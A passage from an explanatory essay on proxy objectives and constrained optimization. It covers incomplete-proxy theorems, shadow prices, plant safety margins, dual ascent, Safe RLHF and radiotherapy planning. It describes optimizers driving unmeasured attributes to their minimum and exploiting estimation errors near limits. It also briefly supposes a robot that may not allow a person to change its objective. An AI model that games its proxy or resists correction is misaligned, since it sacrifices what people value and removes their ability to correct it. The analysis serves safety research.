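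Theorem 1 is a formal version of the remark, with its premises stated. If the robot's changes settle to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. The proof is the same as the argument about the pond. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the resources this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy score, so the state could not have been final.

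An attribute at its minimum does not by itself show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the result "may not even be suboptimal." Suppose we have 10 units of effort to divide among four attributes, and each unit adds 2 to total value if spent on either of the first two and 1 if spent on either of the others. The best plan spends nothing on the last two, and a robot whose objective omitted them would do the same. An attribute at its minimum is harmful only if people would have given up some of the other attributes to get more of it.

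### Four attributes and one hundred units

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harmful case with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use only revenue and engagement quality as the proxy.

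For example, suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement. The squares already add up to 100, so raising one attribute requires lowering another. If the robot raises the first two attributes equally and lowers the last two equally, the results are as follows.

| First two attributes, each | Last two attributes, each | Proxy | True value |
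|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The true value rises from 16 to its maximum of 20, then falls below where it began. The proxy is a good guide for the first half of the optimization, but it keeps rising after the true value peaks, so the proxy alone can't show where to stop. The damage is concentrated at the end. When the proxy reaches 14, the true value is back to 16, and raising the proxy by the last one percent lowers the true value by nearly two more points.

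The starting point also matters. If the feed had started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with most of the attention unused, the true value would have risen from 4 to 14.14. The designers would have had good reason to be pleased with the robot, even though it reduced diversity and well-being to zero.

### When the loss has no limit

In the table the loss is less than two points, because no attribute can fall below zero. Theorem 2 shows when the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of true value u, however low, complete optimization of the proxy brings the true value down to u or lower if two conditions hold (or, if the proxy never settles, below u again and again).

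One condition is that, for every u, the possible states with a value of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The condition fails if, for example, two attributes a and c must satisfy a + c ≤ 10 and the true value is also a + c. The robot could then lower c by a million and raise a by a million, leaving the person exactly as well off as before. When the condition fails, the robot can always optimize some incomplete proxy completely without permanently lowering the true value.

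The other condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum. Suppose the limit is changed to eᵃ + eᶜ ≤ 2 and the robot starts from a = 0 and c = 0, with a as the proxy. Lowering c frees some of the resource, but always less than one unit, so a can never quite reach 0.7. If the minimum for c is −10, the robot ends with a true value of about −9.3. If the minimum is −100, it ends at about −99.3, and lowering c by the last 90 units raises a by only about 0.00002. This result depends heavily on the third premise, because a robot that stopped when the remaining gain fell below 0.001 would leave c at about −6 however low the minimum was.

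Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more recognizable test for the compactness condition. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the resource that the increase uses. The condition holds if three things are true:

- each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows;
- the attributes contribute separately to both value and resource use;
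- another unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of the resource.

The first of these is a form of diminishing returns. It doesn't keep this robot from its corner solution, and it makes that solution worse, because the robot keeps putting resources where they do less and less good.

### Proxies that mention everything

Listing every attribute in the objective may not solve the problem, because a proxy can include them all and still be simpler than what people want. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximizing a proxy is harmful and what problems this creates for applying decision theory. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but objected that it considers only proxies that omit something.

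Cross and colleagues study proxies that rise with every attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. A robot that optimizes such a proxy at least ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But the frontier can include poor states. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible states are bounded, each state on the frontier is optimal for some proxy of this kind. In their example, a restaurant's AI optimizes a proxy that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but bad weights still lead it to give up satisfaction entirely.

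In the four-attribute example, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier and has a true value of 10. A proxy that weights the first attribute 100 times as heavily as each of the others leads to a true value of about 10.3, well below the 14.14 that came from ignoring two attributes. A proxy that gives the first attribute double weight leads to 18.9, so a moderate error in the weights lowers the true value only slightly in this case. The theorem proves that terrible proxies exist, but as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show how likely training is to produce one.

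Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent for its proxy objective to stay safe under full optimization. They say it is unclear whether people could easily avoid the scenarios in earlier papers, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Under their own conditions, the proxy needs an enormous amount of information, by their estimate perhaps millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent. The estimate assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, but the groups still have to be independent of one another. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, since someone who dislikes a blackout in one town will also dislike one in a very different kind of town.

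### Holding attributes fixed and revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and a combination of the two. For these, they also assume that the true value is concave, the limit on resources is convex, and both are smooth.

The simpler remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute missing from its proxy. If the proxy matches the true value in every other respect, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, but the robot may have little room to improve anything. At (1, 1, 7, 7), with diversity and well-being fixed at 7 each, the first two attributes have only 2 of the 100 units between them. They are already using those units in the best way, so the true value stays at 16. In general, the robot can use spare resources or rebalance the attributes in its proxy, but it can't trade them against the protected ones, which in this example would have raised the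 value to 20. The designers also have to protect attributes they may not be able to list, which is why research on impact penalties usually tries to limit changes to the world as a whole.

The other remedy is for the person to check the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or turn it off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a great deal of something unmentioned for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the person should turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which changes things no more than its gains require. At each revision, the person should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. Any increase in that proxy also increases the true value as long as the world stays close enough to its current state, so the robot must move slowly enough to stay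 within that region until the next revision.

For the recommender, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy was the right one at first. Their mistake was to keep using it after all four attributes reached a level of 5, where their sensitivities are equal.

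Revision alone does not always lead to the best state, because the guarantee can stop applying before revision gets there. If the proxy can hold only two attributes and three tie for the highest sensitivity, there is no clear top two. Combining the remedies solves this. At each revision, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the robot might first trade diversity for revenue, reaching (5, 1, 5, 7), with a value of 18. It would then trade well-being for engagement and reach (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the highest true value.

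However, the procedure requires someone to know, at every revision, which attribute would gain most from more resources. The attributes to consider include community well-being, which the designers left out because it was so hard to measure. The model restricts how much a person can tell the robot at one time, but it assumes that the person can see the whole state and judge it correctly. Dantzig did not know that his menus needed a limit on salt until he tasted the brine. When a person overlooks an attribute in this way, revision begins only after some harm has happened, and it helps only if the harm is small enough to undo and the robot still allows the person to change its objective.

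## Explicit constraints and safety margins

Dantzig capped the number of bouillon cubes after tasting a cup of brine. An explicit constraint like his is the most direct of the engineers' four remedies. It keeps a quantity above or below a stated value, even when crossing that value would improve the objective. Solving for the constrained optimum also shows how much the objective would improve if each limit were relaxed slightly, and the people who run chemical plants use this information to decide how close to a limit to operate.

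### What a limit costs

Take Howitt's farm again, in the version with rising costs, and add the family's pond. The farm now has 5.5 acres, the pond covers half an acre, and the family insists on keeping all of it. Writing w, o and p for the acres of wheat, oats and pond, the problem is:

maximize 140 · w − 13.33 · w² + 60 · o

subject to: w + o + p ≤ 5.5; p ≥ 0.5; w ≥ 0; o ≥ 0

Any such problem has the form "maximize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i." William Karush in 1939, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker in 1951, worked out what must be true at the optimum. Their KKT conditions are:

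- ∇f(x) = Σ λᵢ · ∇gᵢ(x)
- gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i
- λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i
- λᵢ · gᵢ(x) = 0 for every i

∇ is the list of slopes, one for each decision variable, and λᵢ is the shadow price, or Lagrange multiplier, of constraint i. Under the first line, any gain in the objective from a small change is exactly offset by the shadow prices of the constraints that the change uses up. The second line requires the solution to stay within the limits. The third rules out negative shadow prices, since relaxing a limit can't make the best achievable result worse. The last line, known as complementary slackness, sets the shadow price to zero for any constraint that is not at its limit.

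On the farm, the price of land is still $60 an acre, and wheat still takes up three acres. The pond adds nothing to the objective but occupies land worth $60 an acre. The first condition can therefore hold only if the limit p ≥ 0.5 is active and has a price of $60 an acre. Keeping the half-acre pond costs the family $30 a year.

Without the family's limit, the only one left for the pond to rest against is p ≥ 0, which is why it vanished before.

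The lecture slides *Duality* show that in a convex problem (a concave objective maximized over a convex feasible set), any point that meets the KKT conditions is optimal. In nonconvex problems, a point that meets the conditions may be only locally optimal, or not even locally optimal. A shadow price is the slope of the optimal value with respect to a constraint's limit, so it predicts the effect of small changes in that limit better than the effect of large ones.

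### Running a plant at its limits

*A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* (Soliman, Swartz and Baker, 2008) states that the economic optimum of a chemical plant generally lies where constraints meet. Making a product purer than the customer ordered uses energy and usually earns nothing extra, and a column with spare capacity could be processing more feed. *Plantwide Control for Economically Optimal Operation of An Ethyl Benzene Process* describes a plant where, at maximum throughput, six active constraints and two purity specifications leave one variable free. Small changes in that variable around its best value hardly affect throughput.

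Skogestad (2017), in *Economic Plantwide Control*, turns this into a design procedure. The engineer defines the cost as feed plus energy minus the value of the products, optimizes a model offline for the expected disturbances, and notes which constraints are active. Simple controllers then hold the plant at those constraints and use any remaining degrees of freedom to control a variable analogous to the marathon runner's heart rate. The main purpose of the optimization is to identify the active constraints, though Skogestad says a good engineer can often guess them.

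His example is a pair of distillation columns that separate a mixture into products A, B and C, each of which must be at least 95 percent pure. B sells for $2 a mole and the others for $1. When energy is cheap, both columns run at their maximum vapour flow. B leaves at exactly 95 percent purity, since the impurities in it sell at B's price. A and C come out purer than required, because any B lost into them sells for half its value. As the feed rate rises, A's purity falls to 95 percent, and then C's does. At 1.49 moles a second all five constraints are active and the plant can take no more feed.

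### The margin and its price

No controller holds a temperature or a purity perfectly constant, because the feed drifts and instruments have errors. A plant whose target lies exactly on a limit could spend about half its time violating that limit, so engineers set the target a little inside it, at a distance called the back-off.

The size of a safety margin depends on what happens if the constraint is violated. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, distinguish thermal limits, which equipment can often exceed for a while, from hard limits whose violation would immediately destabilize or destroy the system. A limit that can't physically be exceeded, such as a valve being fully open, needs no margin. When only the average has to stay within the limit, Skogestad sets the margin, or back-off, equal to the possible bias in the measurement.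 For a hard limit, he adds the largest control error.

Suppose a product must be 95 percent pure, the analyser may be off by one percentage point, and poor control adds fluctuations of up to two points. If the product goes straight to the customer, the target should be 98 percent. If it first goes into a large mixing tank, where the fluctuations average out, 96 percent is enough.

A back-off costs roughly its size times the constraint's shadow price. Suppose that relaxing a reactor's temperature limit by one degree would earn $2,000 a day, and that the temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. A margin of three standard deviations is 4.5 degrees, so it costs about $9,000 a day. If the variation follows a bell curve, the reactor still exceeds the limit for about two minutes a day. A margin of two standard deviations would cost $3,000 a day less, but the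 reactor would exceed the limit for about half an hour a day.

Better control can reduce the cost without adding risk. If it halves the variation, the margin of three standard deviations shrinks to 2.25 degrees and the company saves $4,500 a day. Skogestad calls this reduction in variation, followed by moving the target closer to the limit, "squeeze and shift". Steadier control doesn't help if the thermometer may read a degree too low. Covering that error takes another degree of margin, which costs another $2,000 a day.

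*Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad, 2014) calculates such a margin for a model of an evaporator, which boils solvent off a liquid to raise its concentration from 5 percent to at least 35 percent. The operator can adjust the recirculation flow, the steam pressure and the cooling water. Without disturbances, the best operating point has two active constraints, with the concentration at its minimum of 35 percent and the steam pressure at its maximum of 400 kilopascals.

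They then assumed random variations of about 10 percent in the feed and the inlet temperatures. Their method searches for an operating point and a controller together, so that the plant stays within its limits with 95 percent confidence while losing as little profit as possible.

| Case | Target concentration | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances, no back-off | 35.00% | $693.41 |
| Disturbances, with the controller | 35.26% | $634.76 |
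| Disturbances, without the controller | 39.75% | −$414.92 |

The shadow price of concentration was $229.36 an hour per percentage point. Multiplying it by the back-off of 0.26 points gives about $60, close to the calculated loss of $58.65. The estimate is good even for the large back-off in the last row, at about $1,089 against a calculated $1,108. The steam pressure needed no back-off because the operator sets it directly. A real evaporator would probably need larger margins, since the calculation assumed a linear model, complete knowledge of the plant's state and no measurement noise.

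A wide margin can cost little. Nabil and colleagues also studied a furnace where the target for carbon monoxide had to move 20 parts per million away from its limit of 70, and the total loss from back-off was only $3.93 a day.

The evaporator has three inputs and two active constraints, so one variable is left free and can have an interior optimum. As with Howitt's farm, that optimum depends on a curved term in the cost function. When Nabil and colleagues left the term out, the solution cut the cooling water from 230.57 kilograms a minute to 0.01, which they call unrealistic. Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024), in *Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control at Back-off Operating Point*, studied controllers that solve a new optimization problem at every step. For these controllers, the calculated back-off point is optimal only if the active constraints leave no variable free, a condition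 the evaporator does not meet.

### Correcting the limit with measurements

Back-off covers fluctuations around a known limit, but the model may also be wrong about which settings reach that limit. *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization* (Marchetti, François and colleagues, 2016) calls it "quite hazardous" to apply a model's optimum to a real plant without further safeguards. If the model underestimates a constrained quantity, the settings it recommends will break the limit.

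Constraint adaptation corrects this without repairing the model:

1. Run the plant at the current settings u and measure the constrained quantity.
2. Subtract the model's prediction for the same settings. The difference is the correction ε.
3. Solve the model's optimization problem again with G(u) + ε ≤ 0 in place of G(u) ≤ 0.
4. Move the plant to the new settings, or part of the way, and repeat.

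For example, suppose a furnace must stay at or below 500 degrees and earns more when it burns more fuel. The model predicts a temperature of 400 + 10u at fuel rate u, but the real temperature is 400 + 12u. The highest fuel rate the model allows is u = 10, which heats the furnace to 520 degrees. Adding the 20-degree error to the model's prediction lowers the next setting to u = 8, which gives 496 degrees. The next correction is 16 degrees, so the following setting is u = 8.4, which gives 500.8 degrees. The settings converge on the true limit of about 8.33. The corrected model still has the wrong slope, but it predicts the correct temperature at that setting.

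The first attempt overshot by 20 degrees, and a larger error in the slope could have made each correction worse than the last. Engineers therefore usually take only part of each step, and they may also need extra back-off until the settings converge.

Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme*, report a test on a commercial fuel cell that makes electricity from methane. The program could adjust the electrical current and the flows of fuel, air and cooling air, and it updated these settings every five minutes. At an output of 1 kilowatt, efficiency rose from about 55 percent to 64.5 percent in half an hour and then settled at 64 percent. When the demand for power changed, so did the active constraints:

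| Power demand | Active constraints, besides the power demand itself |
|---|---|
| 1 kW | cathode inlet temperature, air flow, cooling-air flow |
| 1.25 kW | fuel utilization, air-excess ratio, cooling-air flow |
| 1.5 kW | fuel utilization, cathode outlet temperature, cooling-air flow |

Each row has four active constraints for four settings, so the constraints alone determine the answer. The model had to select the right four constraints, but it didn't have to predict temperatures accurately, because measurements showed where the constraints were. This fits the observation in *Process Optimization via Constraints Adaptation* (Chachuat, Marchetti and Bonvin, 2008) that for many problems most of the possible gain comes from activating the right set of constraints.

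The method corrects the position of each limit but not the slopes of the objective. If the model's slopes are wrong enough to favour the wrong corner, measuring the constraints won't reveal the mistake. The method also doesn't generally find an interior optimum. Marchetti and colleagues describe a power kite that had no active constraint, because wind is weaker near the ground and flying at the minimum height never helped. They needed a separate method with more measurements to estimate how the line tension varied with the kite's path. The measurements were noisy, so they averaged over seven loops at a time. This method raised the average tension from about 80 to 135 kilograms.

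### Enforcing a limit through its price

A limit can also be enforced indirectly, by charging the optimizer for the limited quantity and adjusting the charge until the limit holds. This method is called dual ascent. It starts with some price λ, often zero, and repeats two steps:

x ← the choice that maximizes f(x) − λ · g(x)

λ ← the larger of 0 and λ + η · g(x)

The number η sets how fast the price moves. If the choice breaks the limit, g(x) is positive and the price rises. If the limit has slack, the price falls, but never below zero. The price stops changing only when the limit is exactly met, or when the limit has slack and the price is already zero, which is complementary slackness again. The lecture notes *ADMM for grid optimization* apply the method to power dispatch. Generators choose their cheapest output at the current price, and the price then changes in proportion to the gap between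 demand and supply.

Suppose running some pumps on x megawatts of power earns 10x − x²/2, and only 4 megawatts are available. At price λ the most profitable power use is 10 − λ megawatts, so the right price is 6. With η = 0.5, the price goes 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25 and the pumps use 10, 7, 5.5 and 4.75 megawatts. The price is converging to 6, but all four power levels exceed the limit. With η = 1.5, the price goes 0, 9, 4.5, 6.75, and power use alternates between too high and too low, at 10, 1, 5.5 and 3.25 megawatts. If η is above 2, the swings do not die out.

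*Primal-dual Feedback-optimizing Control with Direct Constraint Control* (Dirza, Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad, 2022) tested this kind of control in a simulation of six oil wells that share one compressor. Injecting gas into a well lifts more oil, but the compressor has limited power. Local controllers adjust each well every second in response to a shadow price for power, which a central controller updates every two and a half minutes. The central controller is a PI controller, which responds to the current violation (the proportional part) and the running total of past violations (the integral part).

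The price eventually settled at the right level, but when conditions in the wells changed, it lagged and power use exceeded the limit by up to 7.50 megawatts. Dirza and colleagues then let one well respond directly whenever the power limit was active, while the price continued to adjust slowly. The largest violation fell to 1.03 megawatts. This permitted a smaller back-off, which increased profit by 0.18 percent over 24 hours.

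Researchers who train neural networks under constraints use the same rule, with the network's parameters in place of the valves. The constraint might limit unfairness between groups or the number of nonzero parameters. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) explain in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that the usual update adds each new constraint violation to the multiplier, which makes the update an integral controller.

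The behaviour is also familiar from the plant. The multiplier builds up during a long period of violation, so the network overshoots the required level once it finally complies. The multiplier then falls too far, and the cycle may repeat. Sohrabi and colleagues add a proportional term, building on a 2020 method by Stooke and colleagues for safety-constrained reinforcement learning. In a standard classification problem, every method tested classified the training data perfectly, but only theirs had multipliers that converged to the correct values. They also warn against resetting a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint appears satisfied, because a noisy estimate may wrongly show room to spare.

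Violations during the search matter less for a network trained offline than for an oil field, since only the finished network goes into use. But the shadow price has another weakness when the objective is linear. Xuan and Wang's agent had to visit a required place with probability 0.9 and, half the time, had to choose between that place and its goal. The shadow price of the visit is exactly 1. At any lower price the agent chooses the goal whenever it must choose, so it visits the place only half the time, while at any higher price it always visits. At a price of 1 it is indifferent, and it visits 90 percent of the time only if it randomizes in the right proportion. Dual ascent can come close to that mixture by averaging over many rounds, but its last policy may be one of the two extremes.

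### Agents with a limit on expected cost

A task with a limit d on expected total cost is a constrained Markov decision process. The designer of the box-moving robot, for instance, could count each broken vase as a cost and would then not have to decide how many delivered boxes a vase is worth.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought this approach to policies that are neural networks. At each update, their algorithm approximates how the reward and the cost will change near the current policy, limits how far the policy may move, and chooses the best change that keeps the approximate cost below d. In theory, the true cost after an update is at most:

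d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the move, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest average change in cost that switching to the new policy's actions causes in any state. The guarantee can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 1,400 times ε.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied dual ascent to language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model. Raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgments and a cost model to the harmlessness judgments. They then trained the language model to maximize expected reward with a limit on expected cost, raising the multiplier when the cost was above the limit and lowering it when the cost was below. After three rounds, the share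 of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08 percent for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45 percent.

A limit on expected cost lets very safe answers offset dangerous ones in the average, but a very safe answer to one user does not protect another who receives a dangerous one. Skogestad's mixing tank would have the same drawback if the customer drew from the pipe before it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation" and replace the average limit with one for each prompt.

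Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) also use something close to back-off in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit, test it on separate data, and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is below the actual limit. This bounds the chance of releasing a model whose cost, as measured by the cost model, exceeds the limit. A model could still pass the test while causing harms that the cost model fails to recognize.

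Constraints are also used in robotics. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models in simulated homes to turn camera images and instructions into robot actions while limiting safety cost, a measure of unsafe events. They report safety costs about 84 percent lower than the best earlier method's, with no loss in task success. Xuan and Wang's 2026 planner instead places its constraint on the probability of satisfying a condition over the whole course of a task.

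### Pressure on the limit and around it

All of these methods require someone to first name the quantity to limit. Shadow prices help somewhat with omissions, because an engineer can check which variables have gone to zero or to a physical maximum and ask whether anyone would mind. This check would reveal the drained pond, but not the broken vase if the model has no variable for vases.

An incomplete list of constraints can still help. In the four-attribute recommender, fully optimizing revenue and engagement reduces the true value to 14.1, compared with a best possible value of 20. If the designers require diversity to stay at 5 or more, well-being still falls to zero, but the true value ends at 17.2.

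An optimizer that would gain from crossing a limit will operate right at it, so measurement errors do the most harm there. A small error at an interior optimum makes little difference to the result, as on Howitt's farm. But if a reactor is run at its temperature limit and the thermometer reads two degrees low, the reactor will stay two degrees above the limit all day.

A thorough search makes such errors worse. Suppose 100 plans each exceed a limit on harm by one unit, and the estimates of harm have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a unit. Each plan has about a 2.3 percent chance of appearing acceptable, so there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one does. If harmful plans also score better on the objective, the optimizer will probably choose one of them. A back-off of one unit reduces that 90 percent to about 0.3 percent, but with a million such plans, about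 30 would still appear acceptable. A margin that is large enough for random disturbances may therefore be too small when an optimizer's search can find the errors.

Limiting one quantity can also lead the optimizer to change another instead, as when molasses replaced bran on Dantzig's menu. In the KKT conditions, the land price stays at $60 an acre when the pond is protected, so clearing a hedgerow is as profitable as draining the pond would have been. If oats had diminishing returns as well, keeping land out of production would raise the price of the remaining land and strengthen the incentive to clear the hedgerow.

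Adding limits eventually leaves no feasible choice. The distillation columns can't meet all five of their constraints above 1.49 moles a second, and Nabil and colleagues' furnace has no acceptable operating point without a controller. In such cases a solver reports that the problem is infeasible, which doesn't help the operator decide what to do. Constrained Policy Optimization handles this case by ignoring the reward and changing the policy only to reduce the cost until the limit holds again. In a plant, someone has to decide which limit to relax and by how much.

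## Soft penalties, and the example of radiotherapy planning

Soft penalties let engineers decide in advance how far an optimizer may exceed a limit. Exceeding the limit worsens the objective, and a number called the penalty weight sets by how much.

### Three kinds of penalty in one small problem

People use the word "penalty" for three calculations that can give very different answers. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 10, more is better, and x should not go above 1. The shadow price of this limit is 1, because raising the limit slightly raises the best x by the same amount. Call the part of x above 1 the excess. Instead of imposing the limit, a designer can maximize one of the following:

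- with a weighted penalty, x − c · x
- with a quadratic penalty, x − c · excess²
- with an exact penalty, x − c · excess

The best x then depends on the weight c:

| Weight c | Weighted | Quadratic | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.01 | 1 |

The weighted penalty applies to every unit of x, including the units that nobody objects to, and it doesn't include the limit of 1. The expression is (1 − c) · x, so the best x is 10 when c is below 1 and 0 when c is above 1. When c is exactly 1, all values of x tie. Xuan and Wang's agent switched between extremes in the same way when the weight on its required visit passed 1.

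With the quadratic penalty, the optimum is x = 1 + 1/(2c), which is always over the limit because the penalty for a small excess is much smaller than the gain. With c = 2, exceeding the limit by 0.01 gains 0.01 and adds a penalty of 0.0002. The optimizer increases x until the marginal penalty, 2c times the excess, equals the shadow price. A larger c shrinks the overshoot without removing it, and a very large c makes the objective so steep beyond the limit that many search methods slow down.

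An exact penalty increases at its full rate as soon as x exceeds the limit. Once c is above the shadow price, exceeding the limit adds more penalty than benefit, so the best x is exactly 1. Raising c further doesn't change the answer, so the designer needs only an upper estimate of the shadow price. The drawback is that the penalty has a kink at the limit, and this abrupt change in slope causes trouble for algorithms that follow slopes.

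Weighted penalties do better when returns diminish. For the pumps in the last section, a fixed penalty equal to the shadow price, 6 per megawatt, would hold power use at the available 4 megawatts. But the designer would have to know that price beforehand, because a penalty of 5 leads to 5 megawatts and a penalty of 7 leads to 3.

### Fixed weights in neural networks

People who train neural networks often use weighted penalties for requirements such as fairness or a memory budget, because standard training software easily handles a single sum of loss and penalties. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that penalties are often the wrong default when the requirement is non-negotiable. They recommend starting from the constrained problem and illustrate this with dual ascent, which adjusts the penalty weight during training until the limit holds.

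One of their examples has no correct weight at all. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 (90 degrees) so as to:

minimize cos(x), subject to sin(x) ≤ ε

As x rises, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows. For ε = 0.5 this is 30 degrees. The weighted version minimizes cos(x) + c · sin(x), which is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0 degrees, which meets the limit but maximizes the cosine.

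Setting c to the shadow price, about 0.58, doesn't help. At that weight, the weighted sum is largest at 30 degrees, which makes the solution to the original problem the worst choice under the penalty. When plotted, the possible pairs of cosine and sine form a quarter circle that bulges away from the ideal of zero for both. Minimizing a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards that ideal until it last touches the curve, which happens at an end.

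An exact penalty on the excess of sin(x) over 0.5 solves this problem, but only if its weight is above about 1.73, three times the shadow price. At weights between 0.58 and 1.73, 30 degrees scores better than nearby angles but worse than 90 degrees. A weight just above the shadow price is not enough because the shadow price describes small changes near the limit, and 90 degrees is far from it. Ramirez and colleagues state that their criticism does not apply to classical penalties on violations.

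Ramirez and colleagues found the right x with their own method at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, but they had to use the kind of PI controller that Sohrabi's group had proposed. With plain dual ascent, the steps either oscillated or got stuck at one end of the range.

Even where a good weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with at most 50 percent of its connections active. They began with a weight of 0.001, which left 84.5 percent active, and a weight of 1, which left 25.3 percent. Five more runs, each with a weight between two earlier ones, gave 68.1, 54.2, 39.0, 46.9 and 50.5 percent. They accepted the last run, though it was slightly over the limit, because they allowed an error of one percentage point. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method reached such a target in one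 run.

The experiment is better evidence of how much effort tuning takes than of how much harm a badly chosen penalty weight does. Ramirez and colleagues write that the network that kept only 25.3 percent of its connections lost performance unnecessarily, but its accuracy on the training images was 99.97 percent, compared with 99.99 percent for the network they accepted.

In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues compared weights with dual step-sizes, which set how fast dual ascent changes its multiplier, by trying the same 20 values from 0 to 100 for each. The task was to separate 400 points into two classes of equal size while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at 70 percent or more.

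| Value | Average probability as a fixed weight | Average probability as a dual step-size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 70.0% |

None of the fixed weights hit the target, but 15 of the 20 step-sizes did. One of the five that missed was a step-size of zero, which can't change the multiplier and so amounts to no penalty. In the other four, the multiplier was still rising when training ended. These misses therefore don't undermine the result, and the successful step-sizes span a more than 40,000-fold range.

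In the successful runs the multiplier finished at about 1.83. The grid of fixed weights jumps from 1 to 2.15, so it skips the region where one might have worked, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search may well find one. It is fair to conclude that the range of good weights was narrow in this task, rather than nonexistent as it was with the sine and cosine.

They limit their claim in several other ways. A penalty may suit a soft preference better than a constraint does, especially when nobody can name a sensible threshold. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies have their own settings to choose. A network that satisfies a constraint on its training data may also violate it on new data, though a penalty doesn't fix that either.

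Their last argument is about accountability. Raising a limit from 1 to 2 percent unsafe answers visibly changes the specification, but lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect and look like routine tuning. This matters most when nobody looks closely at the finished product. It matters less in radiotherapy, where planners adjust weights all day but somebody usually checks the finished plan closely.

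### How a planning program chooses a dose

Radiotherapy kills tumours with radiation that has to pass through healthy tissue to reach them. In intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), a machine aims beams from several angles and divides each into many narrow beamlets whose intensities can differ. There are too many beamlets to set by hand, so a planner outlines the tumour and the important organs on a scan (called contouring), states the dose wanted in each, and has a program calculate the intensities from those doses.

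The program matRad's *Fluence Optimization* describes, an open-source planner, minimizes a weighted sum of objectives, each attached to one outlined structure. It can also take hard constraints. In outline, the calculation is:

dose at point i = Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ · wⱼ

cost of the plan = Σₛ pₛ · (penalty for the doses in structure s)

Here wⱼ is the nonnegative intensity of beamlet j, Dᵢⱼ is the dose it delivers to point i per unit of intensity, and pₛ is the weight on structure s. A typical penalty for an organ is the square of the dose above the organ's limit, averaged over the organ. The first line gives a dose for every point in the body, but points outside all the outlined structures contribute nothing to the second line.

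Suppose a tumour needs 60 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) from two beams. One beam crosses the rectum and the other crosses tissue that nobody has outlined, and each gives the tissue it crosses as much dose as it adds to the tumour. If the only penalty is the square of the rectal dose, the best plan sends all 60 gray through the other tissue, and any weight above zero on the rectum gives the same plan. If the other tissue also has a squared penalty, with a tenth of the rectum's weight, the best plan sends about 5.5 gray through the rectum and 54.5 through the other tissue. With half the rectum's weight, the split becomes 20 and 40.

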